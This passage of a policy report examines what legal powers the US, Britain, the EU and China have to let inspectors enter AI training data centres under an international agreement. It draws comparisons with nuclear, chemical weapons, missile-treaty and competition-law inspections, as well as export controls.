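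Nuclear power companies also differ legally from AI companies. They need licences from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), whose rules require them to let the IAEA carry out any inspection the NRC has approved (eCFR). An NRC employee accompanies the inspectors. If someone arrives claiming to represent the IAEA, the company must telephone the NRC within an hour to check. A company that refused an approved inspection would be breaking the rules of the regulator that licenses it.

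The Commerce Department handles places that need no NRC licence, such as factories making specialised equipment. It expected no more than 500 of these, not counting abandoned uranium mines, to submit declarations, and it expected only a few visits a year. Today's AI training sites are more like these factories than like licensed reactors. Anyone who wilfully obstructs a visit faces a civil penalty of up to $25,000, which is less than the price of one H100, though each further day counts as a new violation.

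It is uncertain how well these rules would work against a company determined to resist inspection, because the government planned to avoid using them. Peter Lichtenbaum of the Commerce Department told senators that the most effective way to protect secrets was to avoid visits by sending accurate declarations and answering the agency's questions. That approach is sensible when inspectors have little reason to visit. An AI inspectorate would have many more reasons, and the first visit a company contested could also be the first serious test of this kind of warrant.

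### How Iran's parliament closed the door

Iran signed an Additional Protocol in 2003 but never ratified it. It applied the Protocol voluntarily until 2006, then again from January 2016 under a deal with the United States and other powers in which Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. The United States left the deal in 2018.

In December 2020, days after the assassination of a leading Iranian nuclear scientist, parliament passed the Strategic Action Plan to Lift Sanctions. The law ordered the government to stop applying the Protocol within about two months unless Iran received relief for its banks and oil exports, and it set penalties for officials who did not carry it out. President Hassan Rouhani's government had opposed the bill, but it stopped provisionally applying the Protocol on 23 February 2021. Inspectors kept routine access under Iran's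 comprehensive safeguards agreement, in force since 1974, but lost the wider access that the Protocol had given them. The next year they also lost many of the cameras that monitored the production of centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium.

This law did not breach the Protocol, because Iran had not ratified it. The next law went further by suspending cooperation with the IAEA. It followed Israel's attack on Iran in June 2025, which the United States joined with strikes on nuclear sites. Parliament voted for the law on 25 June, the day after the fighting stopped, and President Masoud Pezeshkian put it into effect on 2 July. Cooperation could resume only when Iran's nuclear sites and scientists were safe and other countries respected its right to enrich uranium. The Supreme National Security Council, a body of senior officials, would judge whether these conditions had been met.

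Parliament did not take Iran out of the NPT, and the safeguards agreement still bound Iran under international law. The law relied on Article 60 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which allows a state to suspend a treaty after another party seriously breaches it. This is a weak argument, because the other party to the safeguards agreement is the IAEA, which had not bombed Iran. Article 27 also barred Iran from using its own statute to justify breaking the agreement. But an Iranian official who let inspectors in without the council's approval would have broken Iranian law.

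The council could also let inspectors back in. In September 2025 Iran and the agency agreed on practical terms for resuming inspections, and that November inspectors were again working at several undamaged sites, according to Qazinform's *IAEA reports progress as inspectors resume work in Iran*. They did not regain access to the bombed sites. Another war with Israel and the United States began on 28 February 2026.

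By November 2026 inspectors' only recent visit had been to the Bushehr power plant, in September (Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*). The agency could no longer conclude that Iran had not diverted nuclear material. Before the 2025 strikes, it had estimated that Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, close to the 90 per cent needed for a bomb. Its director, Rafael Grossi, said in November that it had been unable to track that stockpile for about 18 months. Iran's deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, said inspectors could not visit the damaged sites until the war had ended permanently and Iran's conditions had been met (Asharq Al-Awsat's *غروسي يستبعد تأكيد سلمية «النووي الإيراني» في غياب المفتشين*).

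The 2025 law may not have caused all of this. A government under attack might have kept inspectors out without a statute, and some of the bombed buildings may have been unsafe to enter. The 2020 law is better evidence that national legislation can matter by itself, because parliament imposed it on a president who did not want it. Congress can override a treaty in US law by passing a later statute, so it could also override an AI agreement, perhaps over a president's veto.

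Other countries reacted slowly. The IAEA's board referred Iran to the UN Security Council for non-compliance in September 2026, fourteen months after the law took effect. An AI agreement would need a faster response that does not depend on the state that has barred inspectors. For example, it could require other members to stop shipping advanced chips to that state until inspectors returned. This would seriously threaten most countries, but would threaten the United States less because its companies design most of the chips.

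Iran's conditions also suggest that states may be reluctant to declare sites at all. A government that thinks an enemy might bomb the sites it declares has a reason to keep them secret. An AI agreement could include a promise not to attack declared data centres, though Iran would have reason to doubt that such promises hold in a war.

### Missile plants in private hands

American and Soviet inspectors had fewer problems with private property. The 1987 INF Treaty on intermediate-range missiles mostly opened military bases and state-owned plants to inspection. The Hercules plant in Utah was private, but it had made rocket motors for the army's Pershing missiles. The government was a major customer, so it could arrange access through its contracts and the company's consent. Congress did not pass a warrant procedure like the one it later wrote for chemical plants. The 1991 START treaty on long-range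 missiles allowed similar monitoring at another contractor's plant, Thiokol's in Promontory, Utah.

The inspectors waited at each plant's gate, where they could measure any vehicle large enough to carry a missile stage. They did not need free access inside, so the company could keep most of its manufacturing methods secret. The same kind of check would work for racks of AI chips, but not for a trained model, which can be sent out over a fibre-optic cable.

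Even in this favourable setting, the United States did not want inspectors to go everywhere. Early in 1987 it proposed inspections of suspect sites at any time and place. That summer, when the Soviet Union seemed ready to accept, American officials considered what Soviet inspectors might see at intelligence sites and defence plants, and the United States withdrew the proposal.

AI developers also sell to the government, but they have many other customers and could more easily do without a federal contract than a missile manufacturer could. Unless Congress copied the chemical statute's ban on such contract conditions, an AI agreement could rely on them for data centres that do classified work, but it would need a statute for the rest.

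No treaty now provides for American and Russian inspections of this kind. INF inspections ended in 2001, and the United States left the treaty in 2019. New START, which took effect in 2011, allowed each side up to 18 inspections a year at military sites. The two countries stopped them in March 2020 because of the pandemic. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. It allowed only one extension, which the two governments had already used.

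### How far does the nuclear comparison go?

People who want international oversight of AI often call for an "IAEA for AI". Haydn Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge, sets out one of the more detailed versions in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024). He argues that the comparison is attractive because training frontier models takes huge, expensive and visible facilities. The AI supply chain is even more concentrated than the nuclear one. Each type of sensitive nuclear equipment has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, whereas only one to three companies carry out many of the steps in making AI chips.

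Belfield would start with national rules requiring companies to report large training runs and data centres. An international agency would later harmonise and monitor these systems, and trial inspections of data centres would come in the last of five phases. States without a certified system could not import advanced chips. The American experience supports this order, since an inspector can do little before national law is ready. But Belfield expects building such institutions could take years or decades, and concedes the case would be much weaker if training no longer depended on concentrated computing power.

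Of the nuclear inspection methods, accounting carries over best to AI. Nuclear inspectors compare a state's records with the material they measure, and uranium that leaves one building must turn up somewhere else. Inspectors could count, seal and track chips in the same way. Model weights are harder to track because a thief can copy them and leave the original in place. Inspectors also can't measure past computing time directly. If they return to Iran, they can still weigh whatever uranium they find, but if they lost sight of a data centre for 18 months, only logs and stored models could show how the developer had used the chips.

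The IAEA's procedure for approving inspectors would also suit an agreement with a 24-hour deadline. Under the American Protocol, the United States has three months to reject an inspector after the board approves them, and silence counts as acceptance. It must then issue a visa within a month of a request.

Commercial secrecy is a much harder problem. Nuclear inspectors, like chemical ones, can do much of their work without a company's research plans. For fuel-cycle research that the government does not fund, authorise or control, the United States must only make "every reasonable effort" to provide the information. Private companies do most of the leading AI research, so an AI agreement that copied the nuclear rules would be much stricter about buildings than about the research done inside them.

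Nuclear safeguards also depend on cheating taking time. If enough plutonium or highly enriched uranium for a bomb goes missing, the IAEA aims to detect the loss within about a month. A month would be far too slow for a banned training run, which a large site could finish within hours.

The limits would need frequent changes. Scher and colleagues expect better algorithms and data to make models trained with the same amount of computation steadily more capable, so a threshold that is safe one year may be too high the next. The Additional Protocol allows faster changes than most treaties. The IAEA's board can amend its lists of reportable activities and equipment, and the amendments take effect four months later without a new Senate vote. The United States cannot veto them. Senators accepted this in 2004 because they expected only technical changes. Senators today might not consider a lower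 training threshold technical if it made an American company's next model illegal.

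## How would access work in the United Kingdom, the European Union and China?

In the United States, a judge usually has to approve an inspection if the company objects. In Britain, by contrast, a minister can authorise a chemical inspection, and no court may stop it while it is under way. In the European Union, nuclear inspectors get their right of access directly from a treaty. Chinese regulators can usually inspect a company without a court order, but secrecy laws make it risky to show foreign inspectors anything the government has not approved.

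### Why Britain needs an Act of Parliament

British ministers make treaties under the royal prerogative, a set of powers they can use without a statute. Since 2010 they have normally had to put a treaty before Parliament for 21 sitting days before ratifying it. The House of Commons can delay ratification repeatedly by voting against it, but neither house has to vote in favour. British courts hold that ratification does not change domestic law, because otherwise ministers could in effect legislate alone. The UK Supreme Court restated this rule in 2017, in a case about leaving the European Union.

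Officials also need a legal basis to enter private property. In *Entick v Carrington* (1765), the king's messengers had searched a writer's house on a warrant from a secretary of state. The court held that they had trespassed, because no law allowed the minister to issue the warrant. A minister who sent inspectors to a data centre under an AI treaty alone would face the same objection.

The British government usually gets the necessary legislation through Parliament before it ratifies a treaty. The Chemical Weapons Act became law in April 1996, Britain ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention the next month, and the convention entered into force a year later. Britain therefore avoided the delay in domestic law that kept inspectors out of American chemical plants until 2000.

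### A chemical inspection on a minister's signature

Under the *Chemical Weapons Act 1996*, a secretary of state may issue an authorisation when the inspecting body proposes an inspection. The authorisation must describe the area, state the type of inspection and name the inspectors and the head of the British escort. The occupier can ask an escort to show a copy. The national authority is now part of the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero, which also collects companies' declarations, according to the department's *CWC UK National Authority*.

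The authorisation gives inspectors whatever rights of access the convention's verification annex contains. Parliament used the same method in the *Arms Control and Disarmament (Inspections) Act 1991*, which implemented a treaty on conventional forces in Europe. This method keeps the statute short and prevents conflicts like the one between the American national security veto and the convention, but it also makes the treaty's wording more important. Article X provides for access to a site but specifies little about what inspectors may do there, so a British Act that simply referred to it might get them into a building without clearly letting them read the logs.

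If the occupier resists, the escort can call the police, who may use reasonable force. The occupier commits an offence by wilfully obstructing the inspectors, or by refusing a request from an escort or police officer without a reasonable excuse. Interfering with equipment that inspectors have installed is also an offence while the equipment remains in place. This would cover cameras and power meters in a data centre. The penalty is a fine, with no upper limit if a higher court convicts. Under a separate section, a justice of the peace can issue a search warrant for evidence of an offence, but the inspectors do not need one.

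One clause forbids anyone to challenge the authorisation in court until the inspection is over, or to bring any other proceedings that would delay or affect the inspection. A British minister could therefore avoid the eight hours of court proceedings in the Texas timetable. The minister also need not show evidence that anyone has broken the law, which saves more time because officials would not need a week of investigation beforehand.

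British judges are suspicious of laws that stop courts from reviewing decisions, and in 2019 the Supreme Court read one such clause narrowly. The chemical clause is easier to defend because it only postpones a challenge. The European Court of Human Rights accepts that a later review can sometimes make up for the lack of a warrant, but only if the review is effective. In *Delta Pekárny v Czech Republic* (2014), it ruled against competition officials' search of a bakery company because no court had approved the search in advance or properly reviewed it afterwards.

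A review after the inspection would be less useful to an AI developer whose model weights had leaked. The British inspection provisions let the minister reimburse a company's expenses but, unlike American law, give it no right to compensation for lost trade secrets. Developers would probably ask for that right in return for giving up the chance to stop an inspection.

The word "may" also leaves ministers a choice. If a minister declined to sign, Britain could breach the treaty, and the inspectors would have no power to enter. An AI statute could require ministers to sign within a fixed number of hours, with a narrow list of exceptions.

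### Nuclear inspectors with powers of their own

The *Nuclear Safeguards Act 2000* goes further by letting the IAEA's inspectors exercise their rights under Britain's Additional Protocol without a separate authorisation for each visit. Officers of the Office for Nuclear Regulation, the national regulator, may accompany them, and police may use reasonable force to help. Refusing a reasonable request without an excuse is an offence, even when the request comes from the foreign inspector. A company's directors can also be liable if they consented to the offence or caused it by neglect. The usual penalty is again an unlimited fine, but knowingly or recklessly giving false information can lead to two years in prison.

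American critics of the chemical weapons treaty objected to giving foreign officials this kind of power. Britain has no equivalent of the Appointments Clause, and its courts cannot strike down an Act of Parliament, so the objection there is political. It would be stronger against an inspector from a rival state than against one from the IAEA.

Several clauses would help with AI. The regulator can demand information that the Protocol requires. A company that receives such a demand must answer even if a contract or secrecy rule forbids it, and must keep the relevant records. If officials suspect an offence, a justice of the peace can issue a warrant that lasts a month and covers electronic information "accessible from the premises". Such a warrant could cover logs stored elsewhere, like the Californian ones in the Texas example, if staff could open them from the data centre, but not if only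 the distant office had access.

Under the statute, the British definition changes automatically when the IAEA's board amends the Protocol's lists of nuclear activities and equipment, but new inspection methods need an order from a minister. An AI statute could work the same way. The international body's changes to its lists of chips would take effect automatically, but a minister would have to make an order before inspectors could use a new device on a company's network.

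According to its explanatory notes, the *Nuclear Safeguards Act 2000* was meant to create the legal powers and duties Britain needed to meet its obligations under the Protocol. Passing the Act early did not bring inspections forward, because the original Protocol took effect only in 2004, when those of other EU members did. Britain signed a replacement in June 2018 as it prepared to leave the EU's nuclear community, and ministers could rely on the existing Act with amended definitions.

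### Can British officials enter an AI training site today?

No British statute appears to let officials enter a data centre to check how large a training run is or what it contains. The government's AI Security Institute tests advanced models, but does so by agreement with their developers.

Other officials can enter for other reasons. Health and safety inspectors may visit workplaces. The Information Commissioner can inspect how a company uses personal data, which training data often includes, and can ask a judge for a warrant. Cybersecurity regulators can inspect certain essential services. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, as introduced in November 2025, extended that system to data centres with a capacity of at least 1 megawatt. That is enough to power about 1,400 H100s, almost 90 times the MIRI draft's threshold.

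None of these powers would be a safe substitute for an AI statute. British courts require officials to use a power for the purpose Parliament intended. A safety inspector could check the fire exits in a data hall, but could not use the visit to admit a Chinese inspector to count chips.

### Euratom inspectors

The EU's nuclear inspectors come closest to having a treaty that gives them access to private buildings. Euratom, the European Atomic Energy Community, dates from the 1950s and has the same members as the EU. Its treaty places duties directly on companies. The *Consolidated version of the Treaty establishing the European Atomic Energy Community* (2016) requires anyone who runs an installation for certain nuclear materials to declare its basic technical features to the European Commission, the EU's executive, and to keep operating records.

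The Commission must consult a state before an inspector's first assignment there, but not before later ones. Inspectors who show their credentials have access "at all times" to the places, data and people they need. The state may send its own officials along, provided they do not delay the visit.

If anyone opposes the inspection, the Commission applies for an order to the president of the EU's Court of Justice, who must decide within three days. In urgent cases the Commission can issue a written order itself and ask the president to approve it afterwards. Inspectors still rely on national officials for force, but once there is an order, the state must make sure that they get in. While Britain was a member, its High Court could register a Euratom order and issue orders against anyone to enforce it.

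Three days would be too long under Article X, so an AI agreement would need the urgent procedure. It would also need to specify which court would review the order. EU countries already accept a common court, but the United States and China would be unlikely to let foreign judges order entry to their data centres.

The European Commission can sanction a company that breaks Euratom's safeguards rules by issuing a warning, withdrawing financial or technical help, placing the company under outside administration for up to four months, or taking away its nuclear material. In 1990 it used these powers against a German fuel manufacturer, which went to court (European Court of Justice, *Advanced Nuclear Fuels GmbH v Commission of the European Communities*, 1990). Outside administration could be useful for AI because an administrator could pause a suspected training run. But an appeal suspends a Euratom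 sanction unless the court orders otherwise.

If a state itself fails to correct a violation, the Commission or another member can take it directly to the Court of Justice. *Nuclear safeguards in the European Atomic Energy Community (EURATOM)* says nobody has detected a major diversion of nuclear material since 1958, and credits the combination of inspections, court cases and sanctions. This record is encouraging but weak evidence of how the system would cope with a determined cheat, because most members have had little reason to divert material. The safeguards also do not cover material intended for defence while it is being specially processed for that purpose or is in a military establishment.

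### Competition inspections and the national judge

The Commission also makes unannounced visits to companies that it suspects of fixing prices or abusing a dominant position. Its officials can enter business premises, read and copy records on any medium, and seal rooms (European Commission, *Inspections explanatory note*, 2021). They usually arrive with a formal decision that obliges the company to submit (European Commission, *Investigative Powers in Practice*, 2018). But they cannot force their way in. If the company resists, national authorities must help, with the police if necessary, and some countries require a judge's approval first.

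The Court of Justice set out the judge's role in *Roquette Frères SA v Directeur général de la concurrence* (2002). The Commission had ordered an inspection of Roquette Frères, a French starch producer it suspected of joining a cartel, and a French judge had authorised entry in case the company resisted. France's highest civil court doubted whether the judge had seen enough evidence. The Court of Justice ruled that a national judge must check that the use of force would be neither arbitrary nor out of proportion to the investigation. The judge can ask the Commission to explain its suspicions, but cannot demand its files or decide whether the inspection is necessary. Only the EU's own courts can rule on whether the Commission's decision is lawful.

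National statutes had to allow for this limited review. In Britain, *Inspections under Articles 20, 21 and 22(2)* (2007), a part of the Competition Act, required a High Court judge to issue a warrant if the Commission had ordered an inspection, someone was obstructing it or was likely to obstruct it, and the measures were "neither arbitrary nor excessive".

This compromise could work for challenge inspections under an AI agreement. A judge would protect the company from excessive force but would not have to assess secret intelligence from another country. The compromise would not satisfy the American requirement of probable cause, and it depends on trust in the body that ordered the inspection. European judges can leave the question of necessity to another court, but the AI drafts provide no court to review the executive council's decisions.

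Companies seldom gain much by refusing, because the Commission can fine them up to 1 per cent of annual turnover for obstruction. In 2024 it also fined International Flavors & Fragrances €15.9 million after a senior employee deleted WhatsApp messages during an inspection. The Commission's experts noticed the deletion and recovered the messages. Inspectors might find it harder to detect or recover deleted logs on a large cluster, where software routinely deletes old records every day.

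### What the AI Act allows

The EU's AI Act gives the Commission powers over developers of general-purpose AI models, which can perform many kinds of task. A set of amendments called the Digital Omnibus left the main powers over these models unchanged. The Commission's AI Act Service Desk publishes the amended provisions as they stood on 27 July 2026.

Under Article 91, the Commission can demand documents and information. If these are not enough, or if it wants to investigate a serious risk at EU level, Article 92 lets its AI Office evaluate the model, with access through software interfaces, other technical tools or source code. Article 93 lets the Commission require a developer to reduce a risk or withdraw the model from the market. Article 101 lets the Commission fine a developer that fails to comply up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.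 For a developer with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million.

None of these articles mentions entering premises, though the procedural rules of July 2026 come closer. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (European Commission, 2026) says the Commission can request access to model weights, everything the developer's own employees can reach, and "the infrastructure used for hosting" the model. The Commission can also require the developer to switch off logging that would record what the evaluators did. The rules entered into force on 10 August, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026).

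The reference to "infrastructure" is better read as allowing technical access to the computers than entry to a data hall, though the Commission might argue for the wider reading. The phrase appears in a list of ways to examine a model, and implementing rules cannot add a power that the main law lacks. The implementing rules also don't mention showing credentials, calling the police or applying to a judge, all of which EU law normally covers when officials may enter a building. Even on the wider reading, the computers that host a finished model may not be the ones that trained it.

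It is also unclear how far the Commission could demand access to a model still in training, because the Act's definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models that developers use for research, development or prototyping before putting them on the market. As adopted, the Act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk only when its training exceeds 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. A training run of 5 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP would fall below that threshold but would be illegal under the MIRI draft.

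### A new power of entry for the AI Office

The same amendments did create a power to enter buildings, but it applies to AI systems (products built on a model, such as chatbots) rather than to general-purpose models as such. The AI Office now supervises most systems whose provider also developed the underlying model, and those built into very large online platforms and search engines. Its new powers have applied since 2 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation introducing AI Office's exclusive competence*.

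The amending regulation, published on EUR-Lex, lets the AI Office carry out remote or on-site inspections. Its officials may enter business premises in the EU, examine and copy data, question staff and seal rooms. The rules for dealing with resistance to an inspection closely follow competition law. National authorities must help, with police where appropriate, and the AI Office must apply to a judge where national law requires it. The judge may ask about the grounds for suspicion but may not review whether the inspection is necessary. Agence Europe's *Second compromise on revision of AI Act frames and limits powers* also made the comparison with competition law while governments were negotiating the text.

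A company that refuses can face fines of up to 3 per cent of annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The AI Office can add daily penalties of up to 5 per cent of average daily turnover, or about €2.7 million a day for the developer with €20 billion in annual turnover. It can also order a company to keep data and documents, which would help protect logs.

This is the closest any of the three systems comes to an AI inspection law, but it would not reliably get inspectors into a training site. The power covers the premises of the "operator concerned", and in the AI Act an operator is a company such as the system's provider or deployer. A cloud company that only rents out chips may not be one. At a campus divided like Abilene, the AI Office could probably enter the developer's offices but might have no right to enter the cloud provider's halls. The Office also has no power to enter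 data centres outside the EU, and the AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

The AI Office may appoint outside experts, so it could perhaps bring an international specialist along. But it may use what it collects under these powers only for the purposes of the AI Act, which do not include reporting to an international inspecting body. The EU would have to amend the law to allow such reports, apply these powers to everyone who controls a training site, and cover training before a product exists.

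The EU would have to settle who joins the agreement. It can make treaties in areas where its members have given it power, but national security remains each member's own responsibility. An AI agreement would probably need ratification by both the EU and its members, as large trade and environmental agreements often do. One slow parliament could then delay access to the sites in its country.

### How treaties take effect in China

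China's constitution does not specify whether a treaty automatically becomes domestic law. It gives the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, the permanent body of the national legislature, the power to ratify important treaties. A 1990 law requires the committee's approval for several kinds of treaty, including those that conflict with existing statutes. Some Chinese statutes give treaties priority in particular areas, such as shipping disputes, but China has no general rule that a court could apply to an inspector seeking access to a company's site.

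China's Foreign Relations Law of 2023 calls for "appropriate measures" to implement treaties, but implementation must not harm the country's sovereignty, security or public interests. That condition would not excuse a breach of a treaty under international law, but Chinese officials could cite it to refuse a particular inspection, and a Chinese court would be unlikely to overrule them.

In practice China usually carries out technical treaties through domestic rules. China's cabinet, the State Council, issued regulations on controlled chemicals in December 1995, more than a year before China ratified the chemical weapons convention. Companies must report their activities and accept inspection by the responsible authority, now part of the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. Anyone who obstructs that authority can face a fine of up to 50,000 yuan, about $7,000. The ministry revised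 its more detailed implementing rules in 2018.

China has hosted several hundred OPCW inspections under this system, so it can regularly admit foreign inspectors to industrial sites. But the 1995 regulations mainly concern inspections by Chinese officials, and they do not set out what a foreign inspector can do if a company refuses or how a company could object in court beforehand. The ministry presumably deals with such problems by instructing the company, and many companies would find it hard to resist such an instruction.

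The same approach could be quick for AI because the State Council can issue a regulation without a vote in the legislature. China might therefore create the necessary entry powers well before the US Congress did.

### What Chinese regulators can inspect

China already has more explicit powers over data centres than Britain does. Rules that the Ministry of Public Security issued in 2018 let police inspect internet companies and data centres for compliance with security law. At least two officers must attend and show identification. They can enter machine rooms, question managers and copy relevant information without a court order. The Cybersecurity Law, as adopted in 2016, set fines of 50,000 to 500,000 yuan for companies that refuse or obstruct official inspections.

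China's rules on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require providers to cooperate with inspections by the responsible agencies. Providers must explain the source, size and type of their training data and how their algorithms work, and give technical help. An American regulator would need a new federal statute to demand all of this routinely. The Chinese rules exclude organisations that develop generative AI without offering it to the public in China, so a model for internal or military use could fall outside them.

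These rules also do not limit the size of a training run or let an international body take part. In January 2025 the general office of China's State Council told agencies that only bodies with legal authority could inspect businesses, and that staff without enforcement credentials could not. The instruction aimed to protect companies from excessive inspections, but it also suggests that a ministry should not use its ordinary powers to bring a foreign inspector along. A regulation for an AI agreement would therefore need to authorise foreign inspectors explicitly.

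### State secrets and data law

In China, inspectors may find it harder to get information than to enter the building. The State Secrets Law, which the legislature revised in 2024, covers scientific and technological matters as well as military ones. Officials could classify a developer's training method, its chip supply or the location of a data centre. The law allows disclosure to foreigners if the responsible authority approves and the recipient signs a confidentiality agreement. An AI regulation could grant that approval in advance for a fixed list of records.

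Without such approval, the danger would fall mainly on the Chinese staff. A treaty would probably give inspectors immunity from arrest, but an engineer who searched the logs for them would have none. Illegally giving state secrets or intelligence to a foreign organisation normally carries five to ten years in prison and can bring a life sentence. The Counter-Espionage Law of 2023 also covers data "related to national security and interests", even if nobody has classified it. A cautious engineer would refuse to answer the inspectors' questions until a senior official gave written permission.

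The Data Security Law of 2021 forbids companies to give data stored in China to foreign judicial or law enforcement bodies without official approval. It is unclear whether an international AI inspectorate would count as such a body. Other rules require a government security assessment before a company sends "important data" abroad. The assessment can take 45 working days after the authorities accept the application, so the government would have to complete it long before any inspector arrived.

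Even clear rules would leave the central problem that the officials who decide what is secret work for the state being inspected. A government hiding a training run could classify the evidence without breaking any domestic law. An AI agreement would therefore need to list records that no state may withhold on secrecy grounds, perhaps starting with chip counts and total computing time. The United States would have to accept the same list for its own classified sites.

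### The three systems compared

The penalties below are the maximum for a company, unless the table gives a range.

| System and type of inspection | Source of the entry power | Who may enter | Is a court needed? | Penalty for refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK, chemical | *Chemical Weapons Act 1996* and a minister's authorisation | OPCW inspectors, with British escorts and police | No, and no court may stop the inspection while it is under way | Unlimited fine |
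| UK, nuclear | *Nuclear Safeguards Act 2000* | IAEA inspectors, with British officers and police | No, except for a search for evidence of an offence | Unlimited fine |
| UK, AI training | None found | Nobody for this purpose | Not applicable | None |
| EU, nuclear | Euratom Treaty | Commission inspectors, with national officials if the state asks | Only if someone opposes entry; in urgent cases approval can follow the order | Warning, loss of benefits, outside administration or loss of nuclear material |
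| EU, competition | EU regulation and a Commission decision | Commission officials, with national help | If national law requires it | 1% of turnover, plus daily penalties |
| EU, general-purpose AI models | None; Articles 91 to 93 cover information, model access and corrective measures | Nobody | Not applicable | For refusing information or model access, 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
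| EU, certain AI systems | AI Act as amended in 2026 | AI Office officials, on the premises of the company concerned | If national law requires it | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, plus daily penalties |
| China, chemical | State Council regulations and ministry rules | Chinese officials, and OPCW inspectors whom the government admits | No | 50,000 yuan for obstructing Chinese officials |
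| China, data centres | Cybersecurity law and police rules | Chinese police and regulators; no provision for foreign inspectors | No | 50,000 to 500,000 yuan under the 2016 law |

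## What can national regulators do without a treaty?

Chinese police can already enter a data centre under domestic law. American officials have no equivalent power aimed at AI training, but some older laws give them limited powers. In June 2026 they used export controls to make a company suspend its most advanced models. Several bills in Congress would give outside examiners access to AI companies, though their access rules focus on the developer rather than the data centre.

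### A wartime inspection power

Section 705 of the Defense Production Act is the nearest thing in American law to a general power to inspect industry. Congress passed the Act in 1950, at the start of the Korean War, so that the president could direct private production for national defence. Section 705 lets the president obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise" and inspect a company's records, "premises or property" when this is necessary or appropriate to administer the Act. Anyone who wilfully refuses can be fined up to $10,000, imprisoned for up to a year, or both.

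In October 2023 President Joe Biden ordered the Commerce Department to use the Act to require reports on AI. Developers were to report training runs above 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and companies with very large clusters were to report the clusters' locations and computing power. In September 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a permanent rule with quarterly reports. Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, before the bureau had finished the rule. The scheme relied on written reports and follow-up questions, so the premises clause was never tested on a data centre.

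A later president who wanted to add visits would first have to establish that the power still exists. Congress renews section 705 for a few years at a time. The 2018 renewal ran to 30 September 2025, so whether the section is fully in force in December 2026 depends on later extensions. The president may use the section while the Act is in effect "and for a period of two years thereafter", so even if Congress had let the Act lapse, the government could claim the power until the end of September 2027. A company would reply that the expiry clause ends the whole part of the Act that contains section 705.

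Purpose is a more serious limit. Before using section 705, officials must define the scope of the inquiry and make sure no other responsible agency already has adequate data. The bureau has mostly used it to survey industries the military depends on. A court might accept a survey of AI clusters on that basis, but it would be more sceptical if officials used the section to enforce a limit on training, because the Act contains no such limit. An operator could also insist on a warrant, as the employer in *Barlow's* did, and section 705 has no warrant procedure like the one in the 1998 chemical weapons statute.

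The results would be hard to share abroad. Officials may not disclose information that the president deems confidential unless the president finds that withholding it would be contrary to the interest of national defence. A president would have to make that finding before sending a developer's chip inventory to an inspecting body on which China had a seat.

### Access as the price of an export licence

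Companies in many countries need an American export licence to buy the most advanced AI chips, and the Commerce Department can attach conditions to it. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows officials to visit buyers before granting a licence and after shipment. In 2024 the department created a standing approval for data centres abroad, which let a company import chips without a separate licence for each shipment if it accepted on-site reviews by American officials.

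The company consents because it wants the chips, so the officials don't need a warrant. The host government still has to let them in. Under a 2004 understanding between the two governments, China's commerce ministry arranges visits to Chinese buyers and sends its own staff along. By 2022 these visits had largely stopped. That October the bureau announced that if a government blocked a check for 60 days, the company would go on the Unverified List, which makes it harder to buy American goods. After another 60 days the bureau could move the company to the much stricter Entity List. Visits resumed, and in December the bureau took about two dozen Chinese companies off the Unverified List.

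This is unusually direct evidence that American officials can check equipment inside Chinese companies without a ratified treaty. Those companies allowed the checks because they wanted American goods, so American officials would have little leverage over a training site that ran on Chinese chips. China could try to set similar conditions on its rare-earth exports, but it sells little that would persuade an American developer to let inspectors into a data centre.

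The bureau also has few people for this work, with only about a dozen export control officers posted abroad in the mid-2020s. A current dispute shows what can happen when officials rely on sellers instead of making their own count, which would have settled much of the argument. Megaspeed, a data-centre company based in Singapore and a major Nvidia customer, faces allegations that it helped provide restricted chips to China, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. Hashim and colleagues report that Jensen Huang told Bloomberg he had "counted every one" of the chips Nvidia shipped to Megaspeed, and that Senator Elizabeth Warren challenged this claim at a hearing in December.

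Export licences cannot give inspectors access to the campus at Abilene, because chips that stay in the United States do not need a licence. The closest domestic equivalent is a lease. In 2025 the Energy Department chose four of its own sites, including Oak Ridge in Tennessee, for private AI data centres. As the landlord, the government could reserve a right of entry in the lease and require the tenant to put matching terms in its contracts with developers. This would need no new statute but would cover only a few buildings.

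### Stopping a model from Washington

In June 2026 the US Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. The company had to suspend them for nearly three weeks, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. Export law lets the department tell a single company that it needs a licence, without first issuing a general rule. The deemed export rule, which covers releases of controlled technology to foreign nationals inside the United States, adds to the pressure because a company with millions of users cannot easily tell which of them are foreign.

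No official had to enter a data centre, because the models were already on sale and the government knew what they were and whom to give the order to. With a secret training run, a government would know neither. An export control can keep a finished model from its users, but it does not reveal whether the developer has started training a larger one, and it does not by itself switch off the chips.

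The government also seems to have made little use of technical evidence. CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, apparently examined the model days before it went offline, but its results had little influence, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. The decision came out of a contest among presidential advisers and business leaders. A foreign government watching these events would have learned that Washington can stop a release quickly, but not whether it can tell when a developer crosses an agreed limit.

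### Voluntary vetting and hired auditors

On 2 June, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set up voluntary vetting of advanced models, according to the law firm Buchanan's *AI Legislative Status*. Developers submit models for evaluation by agreement, and Transformer notes that neither they nor other federal agencies have any legal duty to act on CAISI's conclusions. In practice, the vetting may not be entirely voluntary. The administration delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before approving it, and after the June suspension a developer would have good reason to cooperate.

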